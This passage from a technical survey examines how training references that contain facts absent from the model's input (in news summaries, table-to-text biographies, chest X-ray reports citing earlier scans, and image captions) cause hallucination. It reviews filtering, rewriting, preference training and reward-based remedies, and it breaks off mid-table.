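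Rewriting goes further by replacing the unsupported content it removes with supported content. Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, tried this on hospital records. The reference was the section of a discharge summary in which a doctor describes the patient's stay, and the input was all the notes written before discharge. Only 60% of the medical entities in the references appeared in the notes, and 59% of the reference sentences failed the researchers' test of support.

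No set of corrected sentences existed for training a rewriting model, so the researchers created training pairs from sentences that the notes did support. One model corrupted these sentences with plausible but unsupported entities, and a second was trained to restore the originals from the corrupted versions and the relevant notes. The researchers then ran the second model on the 595,300 unsupported sentences. One of those described a patient who was given Robitussin and codeine for her cough. The notes mentioned the cough and BiPAP, a form of breathing support, but neither drug. The new sentence kept the cough, dropped the drugs and added the BiPAP.

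Summarizers trained on the different versions of the references performed as follows:

| References used in training | Output entities without support in the notes | Supported reference entities that the output covers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Poorly supported references removed | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced with sentences copied from the notes | 5.4% | 52.4% |
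| Unsupported sentences rewritten, close to the notes | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten more freely | 5.6% | 57.1% |

The coverage column counts only entities that the notes support, so a model isn't penalized for omitting the others. By this fairer measure, rewriting raised both coverage and faithfulness. Filtering halved the number of unsupported entities but lowered coverage slightly, presumably because it also discarded everything useful in the references it removed.

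Rewriting made the summaries less readable. A clinician rated summaries of ten cases on a five-point scale. Average consistency with the notes rose from 1.5 with the original references to 3.2 with filtering and 3.5 with rewriting, but coherence fell from 3.5 to 3.3 with filtering and 2.7 with rewriting. The rewriting model handled each sentence without regard to its place in the summary. Ten cases and one rater are too few to establish whether the difference between 3.2 and 3.5 is real, so the case for rewriting over filtering rests mainly on the automatic measures. That case may also be weaker for XSum, where the reference is a single sentence and removing the unsupported parts can leave very little.

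### Unsupported but true

All these remedies treat an unsupported detail as a fault. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, object that many such details are true and help the reader. Their example is an XSum article about the refugee crisis that mentions only "Mr Juncker". BART's summary correctly called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

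Cao and colleagues labeled 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. The articles supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 were unsupported but true, 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify, and 55 misrepresented the article. So about half of the added entities were true, compared with fewer than one in ten of the hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues checked. The figures differ partly because Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, where one false addition could make the summary count as false, and because BART is a stronger model than any of the four they studied. Some of the 441 were also easy inferences. For example, one article placed a wedding in Provence, and Cao and colleagues counted "France" in the summary as unsupported but true, though Maynez and colleagues wouldn't have called it a hallucination.

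The objection holds for Juncker, whose first name and office a model can learn from its training data. Rewriting every reference to include only facts from the article would teach a model to leave out facts it learned in training. Maynez and colleagues also accept additions that are true given background knowledge.

But a reader can't tell the true additions from the false ones. In another summary, BART placed the 2014 Sydney siege at "the Waverley cafe" instead of the Lindt Cafe, and nothing in the wording reveals the mistake. If a true addition earns one point and a false or unverifiable one loses one, BART's 862 additions score 20 in total. If a false or unverifiable one loses three, they score -822. The additions are worth including only if the model can identify which ones are likely to be right.

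Cao and colleagues tried to build that ability into training. For each entity, they compared the probabilities from two language models, one that had seen the article and one that hadn't. Both models tended to assign low probabilities to false additions. The researchers trained a classifier on this pattern, then retrained BART on the XSum references with a penalty for entities the classifier labeled false. With a strong penalty, the share of entities absent from the article fell from 42.0% to 32.8%, and the share the classifier labeled true rose from 82.8% to 92.5%. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 43.0.

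The second of those gains was measured with the same classifier that supplied the penalty, so it deserves somewhat less weight. The classifier correctly classified 91% of the entities in the researchers' own test set and 78% in a set derived from the annotations of Maynez and colleagues. A separate measure that checks grammatical relations against the article also improved, from 34.6 to 40.8. The method acts as a rough correctness threshold, keeping an addition if the model has grounds for confidence in it. It works best for public figures and well-known events, and it can't help with details such as the age of an unnamed cyclist.

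### Biographies written from tables

Tables leave less room than news articles for argument about what the source implies. WikiBio pairs tables of facts about people with sentences from their Wikipedia biographies, and a model has to write the sentence from the table. In one example from *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), the table for Susan Blu lists her birth date, her birthplace in Minnesota and her work as an actress, director and casting director. The reference adds that she is sometimes credited as Sue Blu, is a voice actress, and has worked in Canadian film and television.

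Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, had three people judge each reference in a set from WikiBio, and found that 62% contained information that the table didn't support. They kept the references but introduced a new metric, PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table). It gives each word or short phrase g a weight w(g) between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the table is to support g. In the simplest version, w(g) is the share of the phrase's words that appear in the table.

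When PARENT computes precision, a phrase in the model's output earns

credit(g) = r(g) + (1 − r(g)) · w(g),

where r(g) is 1 if the reference contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. (For repeated phrases, r(g) is the share of the occurrences that the reference matches.) Precision is the average credit. A phrase can therefore earn full credit from either the reference or the table. Coverage of the reference is

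Σ w(g) · matched(g) / Σ w(g) · count(g),

where both sums run over the phrases in the reference, count(g) is how often a phrase occurs there and matched(g) is how many of those occurrences the output reproduces. A reference phrase with no support in the table has a weight of 0 and drops out. PARENT does this for phrases of one to four words, combines the result with a measure of how much of the table the output covers, and turns precision and coverage into an F-score.

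Dhingra and colleagues illustrate the metric with Michael Dahlquist. He is described in the reference as "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". His table lists his occupation as drummer and his birthplace as Seattle, Washington, but doesn't include a band. The figures below apply the two formulas only to single words and leave out small words such as "in", so "drummer" and "Seattle" have a weight of 1, and "band" and "Silkworm" have a weight of 0.

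| Output | Precision against the reference alone | Coverage of the whole reference | PARENT-style precision | PARENT-style coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A drummer in the band Silkworm | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The output that names Silkworm, which a model could only have guessed, scores best against the reference alone, but the output that sticks to the table scores best once the table's weights are used. For the full sentences, Dhingra and colleagues report ROUGE scores of 0.77 for the false claim about the Grateful Dead and 0.70 for the correct sentence about Seattle. PARENT ranks the correct sentence higher, at 0.84 to the false claim's 0.76.

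One remaining gap is that "Silkworm" still gets full precision in the last row because it matches the reference. Dhingra and colleagues accept this because they consider a system very unlikely to produce such a name by chance. Stock descriptions that fit a large share of people are easier to guess. A lucky match can't add to coverage, though, so guessing helps the score only when the guess is more likely to match the reference than the output's average phrase is to earn credit. A model whose output is otherwise fully supported therefore gains nothing by guessing.

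A second version of PARENT estimates w(g) from how often a word in the references accompanies a word in the tables. It handles paraphrases better, but noise in the references can affect the weights. For example, if "band" often appears in the biographies of people whose tables list "drums", it will count as partly supported. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* describes a later variant, PARENT-T, that computes both precision and coverage from the table alone. This removes any credit for matching an unsupported phrase in the reference, but the metric also loses the reference as a guide to which facts matter and how a sentence should read.

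Dhingra and colleagues compared the metrics with people's preferences between pairs of texts for 1,100 tables. Across 13 versions of one model, ROUGE had a correlation of −0.59 with those preferences, and the simpler version of PARENT had a correlation of 0.76. Anyone tuning that model by ROUGE would have tended to pick the versions that people liked less. However, the instructions told people to count unsupported information against a text even if it was true, which Cao and colleagues would presumably not have done, and this favors a metric built on the same principle.

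PARENT changed only the score, so a model trained on WikiBio's references would still learn to add nicknames and nationalities. Filippova's *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) changed the training instead. It labels each reference with an estimate of how far the text goes beyond its table and includes that label in the model's input. The method keeps every training example, and the model can learn to associate the extra details with the label. A user can then request text with the label for little or no hallucination. The method improved results on WikiBio, but when Adams and colleagues tried a version of it on hospital records, the share of unsupported entities fell only from 36.8% to 36.5%. For ToTTo, another dataset of tables and sentences from Wikipedia, human annotators removed phrases that the table didn't support before any model trained on the sentences.

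### Summaries without human references

Recent work can avoid the journalist's sentence. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people preferred summaries by large language models to the references in standard datasets. Huang, Yan and colleagues kept the articles from XSum and two other datasets but had four open-weight models write new summaries. GPT-4o then marked the passages in these summaries that the articles didn't support.

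It found such passages in 25% of the XSum summaries by Llama 3.1 8B and 70% of those by the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. These models were prompted and had not been fine-tuned on BBC introductions for the task. Bad references therefore can't be the only cause of unsupported summaries, since weak models produce many without them.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on both faithful and unfaithful summaries. They used the ordinary likelihood loss for the faithful ones. For the unfaithful ones, their most stable method adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each token marked as unsupported, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This loss grows as the model becomes more confident in the token, and leaving the token out adds no loss. With Llama 3.1 8B on a set of chat dialogues, the method achieved a faithfulness rating of 4.75, compared with 4.58 for training on the faithful summaries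 alone.

That rating came from G-Eval, which asks a language model to compare a summary with its source. The other two measures in the study also work without a reference, so the scores can't depend on facts that appear in a reference but not in the source. But Maynez and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a system can game a measure of support by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always supports. They recommended using such measures together with reference-based ones. Huang and colleagues report no measure of coverage, so their models may have become more faithful partly by saying less.

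Another concern is that GPT-4o both marked the training data and produced the G-Eval ratings, so any unsupported detail it tends to miss would not be penalized in training or lower the ratings. AlignScore, which comes from a different model, also improved. But Flores and Cohan found that an earlier model, GPT-4, failed to detect that the abstracts did not support the dates in the Cochrane references.

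Researchers also still measure overlap with references. Flores and Cohan reported ROUGE in 2024, and the BLEU and keyword rewards of 2025 and 2026 use overlap in training. Neither reward depends on whether the model could have known the words it matched.

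## Chest X-ray reports that refer to scans the model was not given

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray usually compares it with the patient's earlier ones, and the report describes what the new image shows and what has changed. Developers of report-writing models have often used these reports as references while giving the model only the new image. If a reference calls the heart "slightly enlarged, unchanged from the prior radiograph", the model can detect the enlargement from the new image, but not whether the heart's size has changed. Some models also receive the radiologist's note of which earlier exams were available, but not what those exams showed.

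Much of the research uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images with their reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the reports for 18 words that signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "previous", and found at least one in 76.3% of them. The share that refer to an earlier scan may be somewhat lower, because "change" also appears in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine", which describe only the current image.

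### Why "unchanged" is a good guess

*Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the statements about change in MIMIC-CXR's follow-up reports. "No change" accounted for 59%, improvement for 10% and worsening for 11%. Most of the rest concerned tubes and other devices. So when a radiologist comments on how a condition has developed, the comment is "no change" nearly three times in four. Under reference-based F1, a guess that is more than 50% likely to be right is always worth making, and "no change" is well above that threshold.

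Wang and colleagues then scored seven models on 1,755 follow-up reports. For each kind of change, they calculated an F1 score against the reference. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Does it receive earlier exams? | No change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | No | 54.5 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| MedVersa | No | 52.2 | 12.0 | 17.3 |
| L_R2Gen, a version of R2Gen for follow-ups | Yes | 59.3 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
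| MAIRA-2 | Yes | 67.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Libra | Yes | 66.5 | 22.4 | 24.3 |

R2Gen scores 54.5 on "no change" even though it is given no earlier exams. Its combined score for all three kinds of change is 45.3, only about three points below MLRG, which receives earlier images and reports. Anyone who looked only at the combined score could conclude that R2Gen has some ability to track disease.

*Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines BiomedGPT's attention weights, which roughly indicate which parts of the image the model uses for each word. For "endotracheal", the weights were concentrated around the windpipe. For "unchanged" and "stable", they were spread over the background and medical devices. The paper shows only a few examples, but we would expect this pattern if "unchanged"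 and "stable" came from habits of phrasing and not from the image.

"The pleural effusion is stable" makes two claims. The image can support the claim that there is fluid around the lung. The claim that the fluid hasn't changed relies on a comparison that never took place, so it is fabricated even if it is true. Li and colleagues warn that a false "stable" can delay treatment and a false "worsening" can lead to unnecessary procedures. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe a less obvious problem in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*. "Cardiac size is unchanged" leaves out whether the heart is normal or enlarged, which the model could have determined from the image.

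### Deleting or rewriting the comparisons

The simplest remedy is to delete every training sentence that mentions an earlier exam. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) did this for RadTex, a model trained on MIMIC-CXR. At first, 43.0% of the model's reports referred to exams it had never received. Deleting the sentences and restarting training cut such references by 99.8%. CheXpert F1, which measures whether the generated report and the reference mention the same conditions, fell by 4.0%.

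Accuracy probably fell because deleting the comparisons also deleted findings. One MIMIC-CXR report describes more opacity at the base of the right lung than in the prior radiograph, consistent with pneumonia. Deleting that sentence removes the pneumonia from the reference. But the deletions slightly improved the classification of images by condition, raising the average area under the curve from 78.7 to 79.3.

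The 99.8% is probably too high, because Quigley and colleagues used the same rule to delete sentences and to count the remaining references. As they describe it, the rule matched only "prior" and "compar", so a model could imply a comparison in other words without being counted. In the paper's sample report from the finished RadTex, the contours of the mediastinum are "stable in appearance" and an effusion is "residual".

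Rewriting is meant to keep the finding and remove only the comparison. Ramesh and colleagues edited 103 reports by hand and used most of them to develop two automatic methods. One flagged sentences that mentioned earlier exams and had GPT-3 rewrite them. The other, GILBERT, labeled each word "keep" or "remove". GILBERT was cheaper and matched the hand-edited versions better, with an F1 of 0.84 against 0.56, so they ran it on all 226,759 reports. The number of comparison words fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074.

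Because GILBERT can only remove words, it sometimes leaves fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." And if the radiologist wrote only "heart size is stable", no editor can work out the size from the text alone. For the test set, Ramesh and colleagues had a radiologist and two medical students replace such phrases with a description of the heart's current state.

Ramesh and colleagues then trained the same report system on the original and the edited reports. It builds a report by selecting the existing sentences that best match the image. When it selected three sentences, training on the edited reports raised RadGraph F1, which measures overlap in clinical terms and the relations between them, from 0.108 to 0.111 on the hand-edited test set. Other measures also rose slightly. The paper illustrates the drop in invented comparisons with examples but gives no rate, so the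 result is better evidence that rewriting preserves accuracy than of how much fabrication it prevents.

### Penalizing the comparisons

Banerjee and colleagues tried to stop a model already trained on MIMIC-CXR from referring to scans it was not given. They had GPT-4 edit 19,806 reports line by line. It changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present", for example, and deleted lines with no information about the current image.

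They used the edited and original versions as pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one text over another. For each text, let Δ be the log-probability that the model in training gives it minus the log-probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β(Δ_edited − Δ_original)),

where β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the original report to the edited one. Since most lines are the same in both versions, Banerjee and colleagues also tried giving those lines half weight or no weight. For comparison, they fine-tuned the starting model on the edited reports alone.

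| Training | Lines per report that mention earlier exams | Reports with at least one | RadGraph F1, original test references | RadGraph F1, edited test references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 51.6% | 0.2005 | 0.1924 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 0.2604 | 0.2521 |
| DPO, all lines weighted equally | 0.42 | 27.4% | 0.1937 | 0.1932 |
| DPO, shared lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 0.1746 | 0.1755 |
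| DPO, shared lines ignored | 0.39 | 25.2% | 0.1968 | 0.1952 |

DPO cut the number of lines referring to earlier exams by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while supervised fine-tuning barely changed it. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data isn't enough and that the DPO loss is necessary. But GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references to earlier exams from the training reports. By their count, the 19,806 edited reports still had 23,169 lines with such references, or 1.17 per report. The fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 per report, so it may have reproduced the frequency in its training data, as likelihood training should. RadTex, which learned from scratch on more thoroughly filtered reports, suggests that better data can work without DPO.

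DPO is less sensitive to careless editing because a comparison that GPT-4 missed appears in both versions of a report and so has little effect on the difference between them. Most of the training signal comes from the lines GPT-4 changed.

Suppressing comparisons too strongly can introduce other errors. A radiologist or a radiology resident checked each model's reports on 33 of the X-rays, without knowing which model had written them. They found a clinically significant error in 64% of the starting model's reports, 64% of those from equal-weight DPO, and 85% of those from the version with shared lines at half weight, which removed the most comparisons. With only 33 cases, the size of the difference is uncertain, but RadGraph F1 also fell most for that version.

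Li and colleagues tried to suppress comparisons with earlier exams without retraining the model. They measured how a model's internal activations differ between original and edited versions of a report, extracted a direction common to different kinds of comparison, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction as the model wrote. With BiomedGPT on MIMIC-CXR, sentences with comparison words fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per report, and an F1 score for 14 conditions rose from 0.22 to 0.32. With a second model, a classifier detected slightly more references to earlier exams after the intervention, and a third model's reports contained almost none before it. In one example, the intervention removed more than comparisons, and BiomedGPT's new report no longer mentioned the severely enlarged heart and pacemaker leads it had originally described.

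### When the test references still mention earlier exams

The last two columns of the table show how Banerjee and colleagues scored every model on the same 1,383 X-rays, once against the original reports and once against versions edited by GPT-4. The starting model has a higher RadGraph F1 than all three DPO models against the originals, but two of the DPO models score higher than it does against the edited versions. Of these differences, only the half-weight model's lower score against the originals is statistically significant.

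The effect is clearer on RadCliQ, a combined measure designed to reflect radiologists' judgments, where lower scores are better. Equal-weight DPO improved the score by 0.056 against the original references and by 0.094 against the edited ones, and only the second improvement was statistically significant. The half-weight version was worse than the starting model when scored against the original references but better when scored against the edited ones. The edited test reports still contained some comparisons, so a fully cleaned test set would probably favor the DPO models a little more.

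Invented comparisons have to be counted separately, because RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ are not a good check for them, even on a cleaned test set. The fine-tuned model had by far the best scores on both metrics against both sets of references, yet 56% of its reports mentioned exams it had not been given.

In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the style of reference reports can also change how models rank. They rewrote the reports without changing the clinical meaning, and radiologists confirmed this for 98.8% of the pairs they checked. When the rewritten MIMIC-CXR references condensed the normal findings, Libra fell from first to second place on RadCliQ and CheXOne rose from third to first. Small score differences between a cleaned model and an uncleaned one may therefore be weak evidence of which reads X-rays better.

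### Giving the model the earlier scans

Li and colleagues object that cleaning the training data leaves a model unable to describe real changes even when an earlier scan is available. The alternative is to keep the comparisons in the references and give the model the scans the radiologist compared. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds to the model's input up to two earlier exams with their reports, further views of the chest, the reason for the scan and notes on how it was taken.

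To test whether training with the added context reduced invented comparisons, researchers trained two versions of MedGemma-4B, one with the context and one without, and tested both without it. Words such as "unchanged" or "new" appeared in 22.9% of the findings sections written by the version trained without context, and in 10.7% of those written by the version trained with it. In the impression sections, which summarize the diagnosis, the shares were 43.8% and 25.8%. The version trained with context had partly learned to make comparisons only when it had something to compare.

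Part of the remainder may come from references that still contain unavailable facts. One report calls a collapsed lung "new from prior exam", but the dataset has no earlier exam for that patient. The word list also includes terms such as "recent" and "developing", which don't always imply a comparison.

Accuracy improved when the context was available at test time too. On the main test set, MedGemma's F1 for clinical findings rose from 40.2 to 43.4 in the findings section and from 52.7 to 57.1 in the impression. The earlier exams account for little of the gain. Kang and colleagues added the types of context one at a time, and the last step, which added the earlier exams and the note on which exams the radiologist had compared, raised F1 by 0.3 points for findings and 1.2 for impressions.

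A model given earlier scans has the evidence it needs to report changes, but it still has to detect them. In the results from Wang and colleagues, even the best models with access to earlier exams had F1 scores below 25 for improvement and worsening. L_R2Gen scored below 5 on both. *STRIVE* (2026), which presents a system for follow-up reports, reprints another system's report that describes the heart, lungs, blood vessels, bones and a catheter in turn as unchanged. In such errors, the model fails to use evidence it has, so grading against the radiologist's comparison can now reward it for examining the images more closely.

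### Scoring the comparisons

Metrics for comparisons between scans are improving, but they mostly assume that the model was given an earlier scan. *STRIVE* checks reports against 3,275 statements of change from the references. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) notes that two earlier metrics match words for change without checking that they refer to the same place in the body. The newer LunguageScore also matches the finding and the point in time. Wang and colleagues' three separate scores are the most useful for detecting guesses, because a model that always writes "unchanged" scores zero on two of them.

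None of this helps a model that receives only one image. GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to list a report's errors, has separate error categories for mentioning a comparison that isn't in the reference and omitting one that is. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) shows its output. If the reference describes an effusion as larger than before, a model without the earlier scan can avoid the omission error only by guessing. A fair test of such a model would remove comparisons from the references and count any in the output as errors.

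### Which remedy fits which use

A model used in a screening van or clinic with no access to earlier images has no legitimate reason to make comparisons, so rewriting the references to remove them before training is the best fit. Deleting whole sentences takes less work and may be good enough if a small loss of accuracy is acceptable. If a developer already has a trained model and can't retrain it from scratch, DPO is a better-supported choice than changing activations, provided that radiologists check the result for new errors.

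A hospital with an image archive should supply the earlier scans, because its doctors want follow-up reports largely to track change. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer describes its own system, which automatically compares scans whenever an earlier one is available. For subtle changes, the system reads each scan separately and then compares the two readings.

*TALON* (2026) uses one model for patients with no earlier scans, one earlier exam or a longer history. The references for first visits still need cleaning, or the model will learn to invent comparisons for those patients. A simple word search can catch many of the comparisons that remain. Banerjee and colleagues used a list of 43 word fragments, and its count of lines mentioning earlier exams agreed with the expert's in 135 of 165 generated reports. Most of its errors were overcounts, which a radiologist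 can check quickly.

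## Image captions and questions about images

Like radiologists' reports, captions of ordinary photographs often state things that the image alone can't show, because their writers know who is in the picture and where and when it was taken. Other captions mention details that are visible in the picture but that a weak model can't make out. And sometimes the picture never reaches the model, perhaps because an upload failed, so every visual detail in the reference answer is unavailable to it.

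### Names, dates and places

Many websites attach a short description, called alt-text, to their images. For *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) extracted these descriptions from billions of webpages. The resulting training set has about ten times as many images as MS-COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs.

Alt-text often contains proper names and dates, so the captions were rewritten. Sharma and colleagues call the rewritten captions "hypernymed", because a hypernym is a more general word for something, as "city" is for "Porto". For example, the invented alt-text "Mayor Ana Duarte opens the Ribeira library in Porto on June 3, 2016" might become "politician opens a library in a city". This removes the mayor's name and the date, which the photograph could not have supplied.

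General words are safer, but they can still add details the picture doesn't show. A photograph of a woman cutting a ribbon in front of a glass door doesn't establish that she is a politician or that the building is a library. The rewriting only makes those details easier to guess. According to the documentation for *Conceptual Captions*, the pipeline is meant to balance cleanliness, informativeness, fluency and learnability, and these goals can conflict.

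A fixed rule, like a strict edit of news summaries, also removes names that a capable model could supply, such as "Paris" for a photograph of the Eiffel Tower.

### Counting objects that aren't there

The standard measure of invented objects in captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues proposed in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It has two versions:

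CHAIRᵢ = mentions of objects that aren't in the image / all mentions of objects

CHAIRₛ = sentences with at least one such object / all sentences

If a caption says "a dog chases a frisbee past a bench" and the image shows no bench, its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. For longer captions, researchers usually compute CHAIRₛ over whole captions.

CHAIR combines people's captions of an image with annotators' outlines of its objects to determine what the image contains. Using either source alone gave hallucination rates that were too high. People rarely mention everything they see, so a grader with only the captions would count a real table in the background as a hallucination if no caption mentioned it.

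Rohrbach and colleagues found that the models that scored highest for similarity to reference captions did not always invent the fewest objects. Mentioning a bench that isn't in the image lowers the score only slightly if the rest of the caption matches. To find the source of the errors, the researchers compared captioning models with a model given only the image and one given only the preceding words. The invented bench probably came from misreading the image if the image model also detects one, and from language patterns if the text model also gives "bench" a high probability. The models that invented more objects tended to make language errors.

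CHAIR needs a fixed list of object categories, as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes, so it can't catch an invented name or a wrong color. It also gives a perfect score to a caption that says only "a dog", so later studies usually report it with object recall, the share of the image's objects that a caption mentions.

### Details the model can't make out

Developers often build detailed training captions by having a language model combine several annotations of an image into a long paragraph. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, argue that such captions can harm a model with weak vision even when they are accurate, because the model learns to write longer and more detailed captions than it can support from the image.

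The researchers studied what makes a model stop writing. A model ends a text by producing a special end token, and training on overly detailed captions made LLaVA, an open-weight vision-language model, less likely to produce it. Stopping also depended on the image and the caption so far. The model became more likely to stop when the researchers covered the image with noise, and less likely when they added a second image or hid the beginning of the caption from the model. Whether the model stops seems to depend partly on whether it has described what it can see.

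Ordinary fine-tuning works against this tendency. Suppose that after four sentences, the model gives 30% probability to the end token and 35% to "The", the next word of the reference. The loss is −log 0.35, and training reduces it partly by taking probability away from the end token. Yue and colleagues leave the end token out of the calculation wherever the reference continues. The loss becomes −log(0.35/0.70), which doesn't depend on the end token's probability. Where the reference ends, they use the ordinary loss, so the model still learns to stop.

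In effect, the change removes the penalty for falling silent early. It does nothing about unsupported details earlier in the reference, which the model still learns to reproduce. A short round of extra training on 23,000 detailed captions had these effects:

| Model | Average caption length | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
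| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 100.6 → 79.7 | 50.0% → 40.2% | 15.4% → 12.3% | 77.1% → 75.7% |
| LLaVA (7B) | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4% → 27.0% | 13.8% → 13.2% | 64.8% → 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 (7B) | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 11.1% → 9.8% | 66.3% → 66.6% |

MiniGPT-v2 had the best result, since its captions became 29% shorter without covering fewer real objects. The original LLaVA's captions became 31% shorter but mentioned fewer real objects, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented hardly changed.

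In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) edited the captions to fit what each model could see. Their method, KnowAda, uses a language model to turn each caption into questions. The vision-language model answers each question several times from the image, and a language model checks the answers against the caption. If the share of wrong answers to a question exceeds a threshold, Gemini removes the corresponding detail from the caption or makes it vaguer.

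One caption describes a monorail in Las Vegas with "three limousines" parked below the track. When the researchers asked what kind of vehicle was visible, the model correctly answered "monorail" in six of ten attempts. It gave the right number of limousines in only four. With a threshold of 50% wrong answers, the edited caption keeps the monorail but calls the limousines "vehicles". It also says "a hotel" instead of "the Sahara hotel". The hotel's name is in the picture, in large letters down the side of the building, but the small model couldn't read it reliably.

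The researchers tested KnowAda on DOCCI, a dataset whose human-written captions average 122 words, with a strict threshold of 20%. They fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on either the original or the edited captions, and annotators checked the claims in its output against the images. Fine-tuning on the edited captions raised the share of supported claims from 66.6% to 82.9%. It also shortened the output from 109 words to 55 and reduced its coverage of the reference's claims from 48.1% to 31.8%.

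By those figures, F1 would fall from 0.56 to 0.46, so a developer who ranked the two models by F1 against the full captions would keep the one that gets a third of its claims wrong. The annotators judged only 20 images per model, so the numbers are uncertain. The share of supported claims rose much less for a second model, PaliGemma, from 79.6% to 81.7%, while its coverage fell from 43.2% to 38.9%.

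Yanuka and colleagues also tried shortening the captions in simpler ways, either by deleting whole sentences or by having Gemini remove difficult details without first testing the model. KnowAda balanced precision and coverage better than both methods.

### Separating bad references from weak vision

The KnowAda experiment roughly separates the two causes, because it changed only the captions and kept the same model and images. With the original captions, 33.4% of LLaVA-7B's claims contradicted the image, compared with 17.1% with the edited ones. So the references account for about half of the error rate. Most of the rest probably comes from weak vision, though some unsupported details survive the editing because the threshold keeps any detail that the model gets wrong up to a fifth of the time.

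Each cause needs its own remedy. A better image encoder or a higher-resolution input would let the model read "SAHARA", but no encoder could extract the date of a library opening from a photograph of a ribbon. Captions edited for a weak model also become outdated when a better one replaces it. Even among the three small models that Yanuka and colleagues tested, each could not answer some questions that the others could.

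KnowAda's questions may overstate what a model can see. For example, the question "How many limousines are parked underneath the track?" reveals that there are limousines and a track, and a model might guess "three" without using the image. Asking the same questions without the image would expose such guesses. *Mirage Probes* (2026) similarly compares a model's answers with and without the image to label those that may not depend on it.

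### A reward that discourages saying less

When reinforcement learning rewards captions for naming objects that are in the image, a model can avoid errors by naming very few objects. In *SARGO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a reward to prevent this. Before training, the starting model writes a baseline caption for each image. During training, the model writes eight new captions for the image, and the reward compares each one with the image's annotated objects and with the baseline.

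The score for accuracy is

r = 1 − 0.7 × (share of the objects mentioned that aren't annotated) − 0.3 × (1 if there is any such object, otherwise 0).

Let C be the share of annotated objects that the new caption mentions, and C₀ the share that the baseline mentions. If C is lower, the relative loss is ℓ = (C₀ − C)/C₀. If C is higher, the relative gain is g = (C − C₀)/(1 − C₀). The reward combines a penalty for inaccuracy, a, with a penalty for poor coverage, b:

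a = 1 − (1 − ℓ) · r

b = ½ + ½√ℓ − ½g

reward = q · (1 − √((a² + b²)/2)).

Losing coverage therefore lowers a caption's score twice, through b and through the lower credit for accuracy in a. The factor q falls below 1 if the caption has less than 35% of the baseline's words or repeats itself more than the baseline does.

As an illustration, suppose an image has ten annotated objects, and the baseline caption names six of them plus two that aren't there. With q at 1, the formulas give these rewards:

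| New caption | Real objects | Invented objects | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects as the baseline | 6 | 2 | 0.51 |
| Leaves out the invented objects | 6 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Also leaves out three real ones | 3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Leaves out the invented objects and adds two real ones | 8 | 0 | 0.82 |

The three-object caption is free of errors but scores lower than the baseline, which has two.

The reward still leaves an incentive to guess. If a caption names six real objects and no invented ones, adding a seventh raises the expected reward if its chance of being right is above 0.53. Once the caption contains an invented object, the 0.3 penalty for having any error already applies, so the threshold for the next guess falls to 0.33. A model that detects a dining table but no chairs might therefore get a higher expected reward by mentioning chairs. The reward can encourage guesses about objects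 the model can't detect clearly, because the annotations include such objects, but it can't encourage the model to invent names or dates, which the annotations don't include.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time while training Qwen3-VL-4B, an open-weight model. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, they measured the following:

| Training | CHAIR | Coverage of objects |
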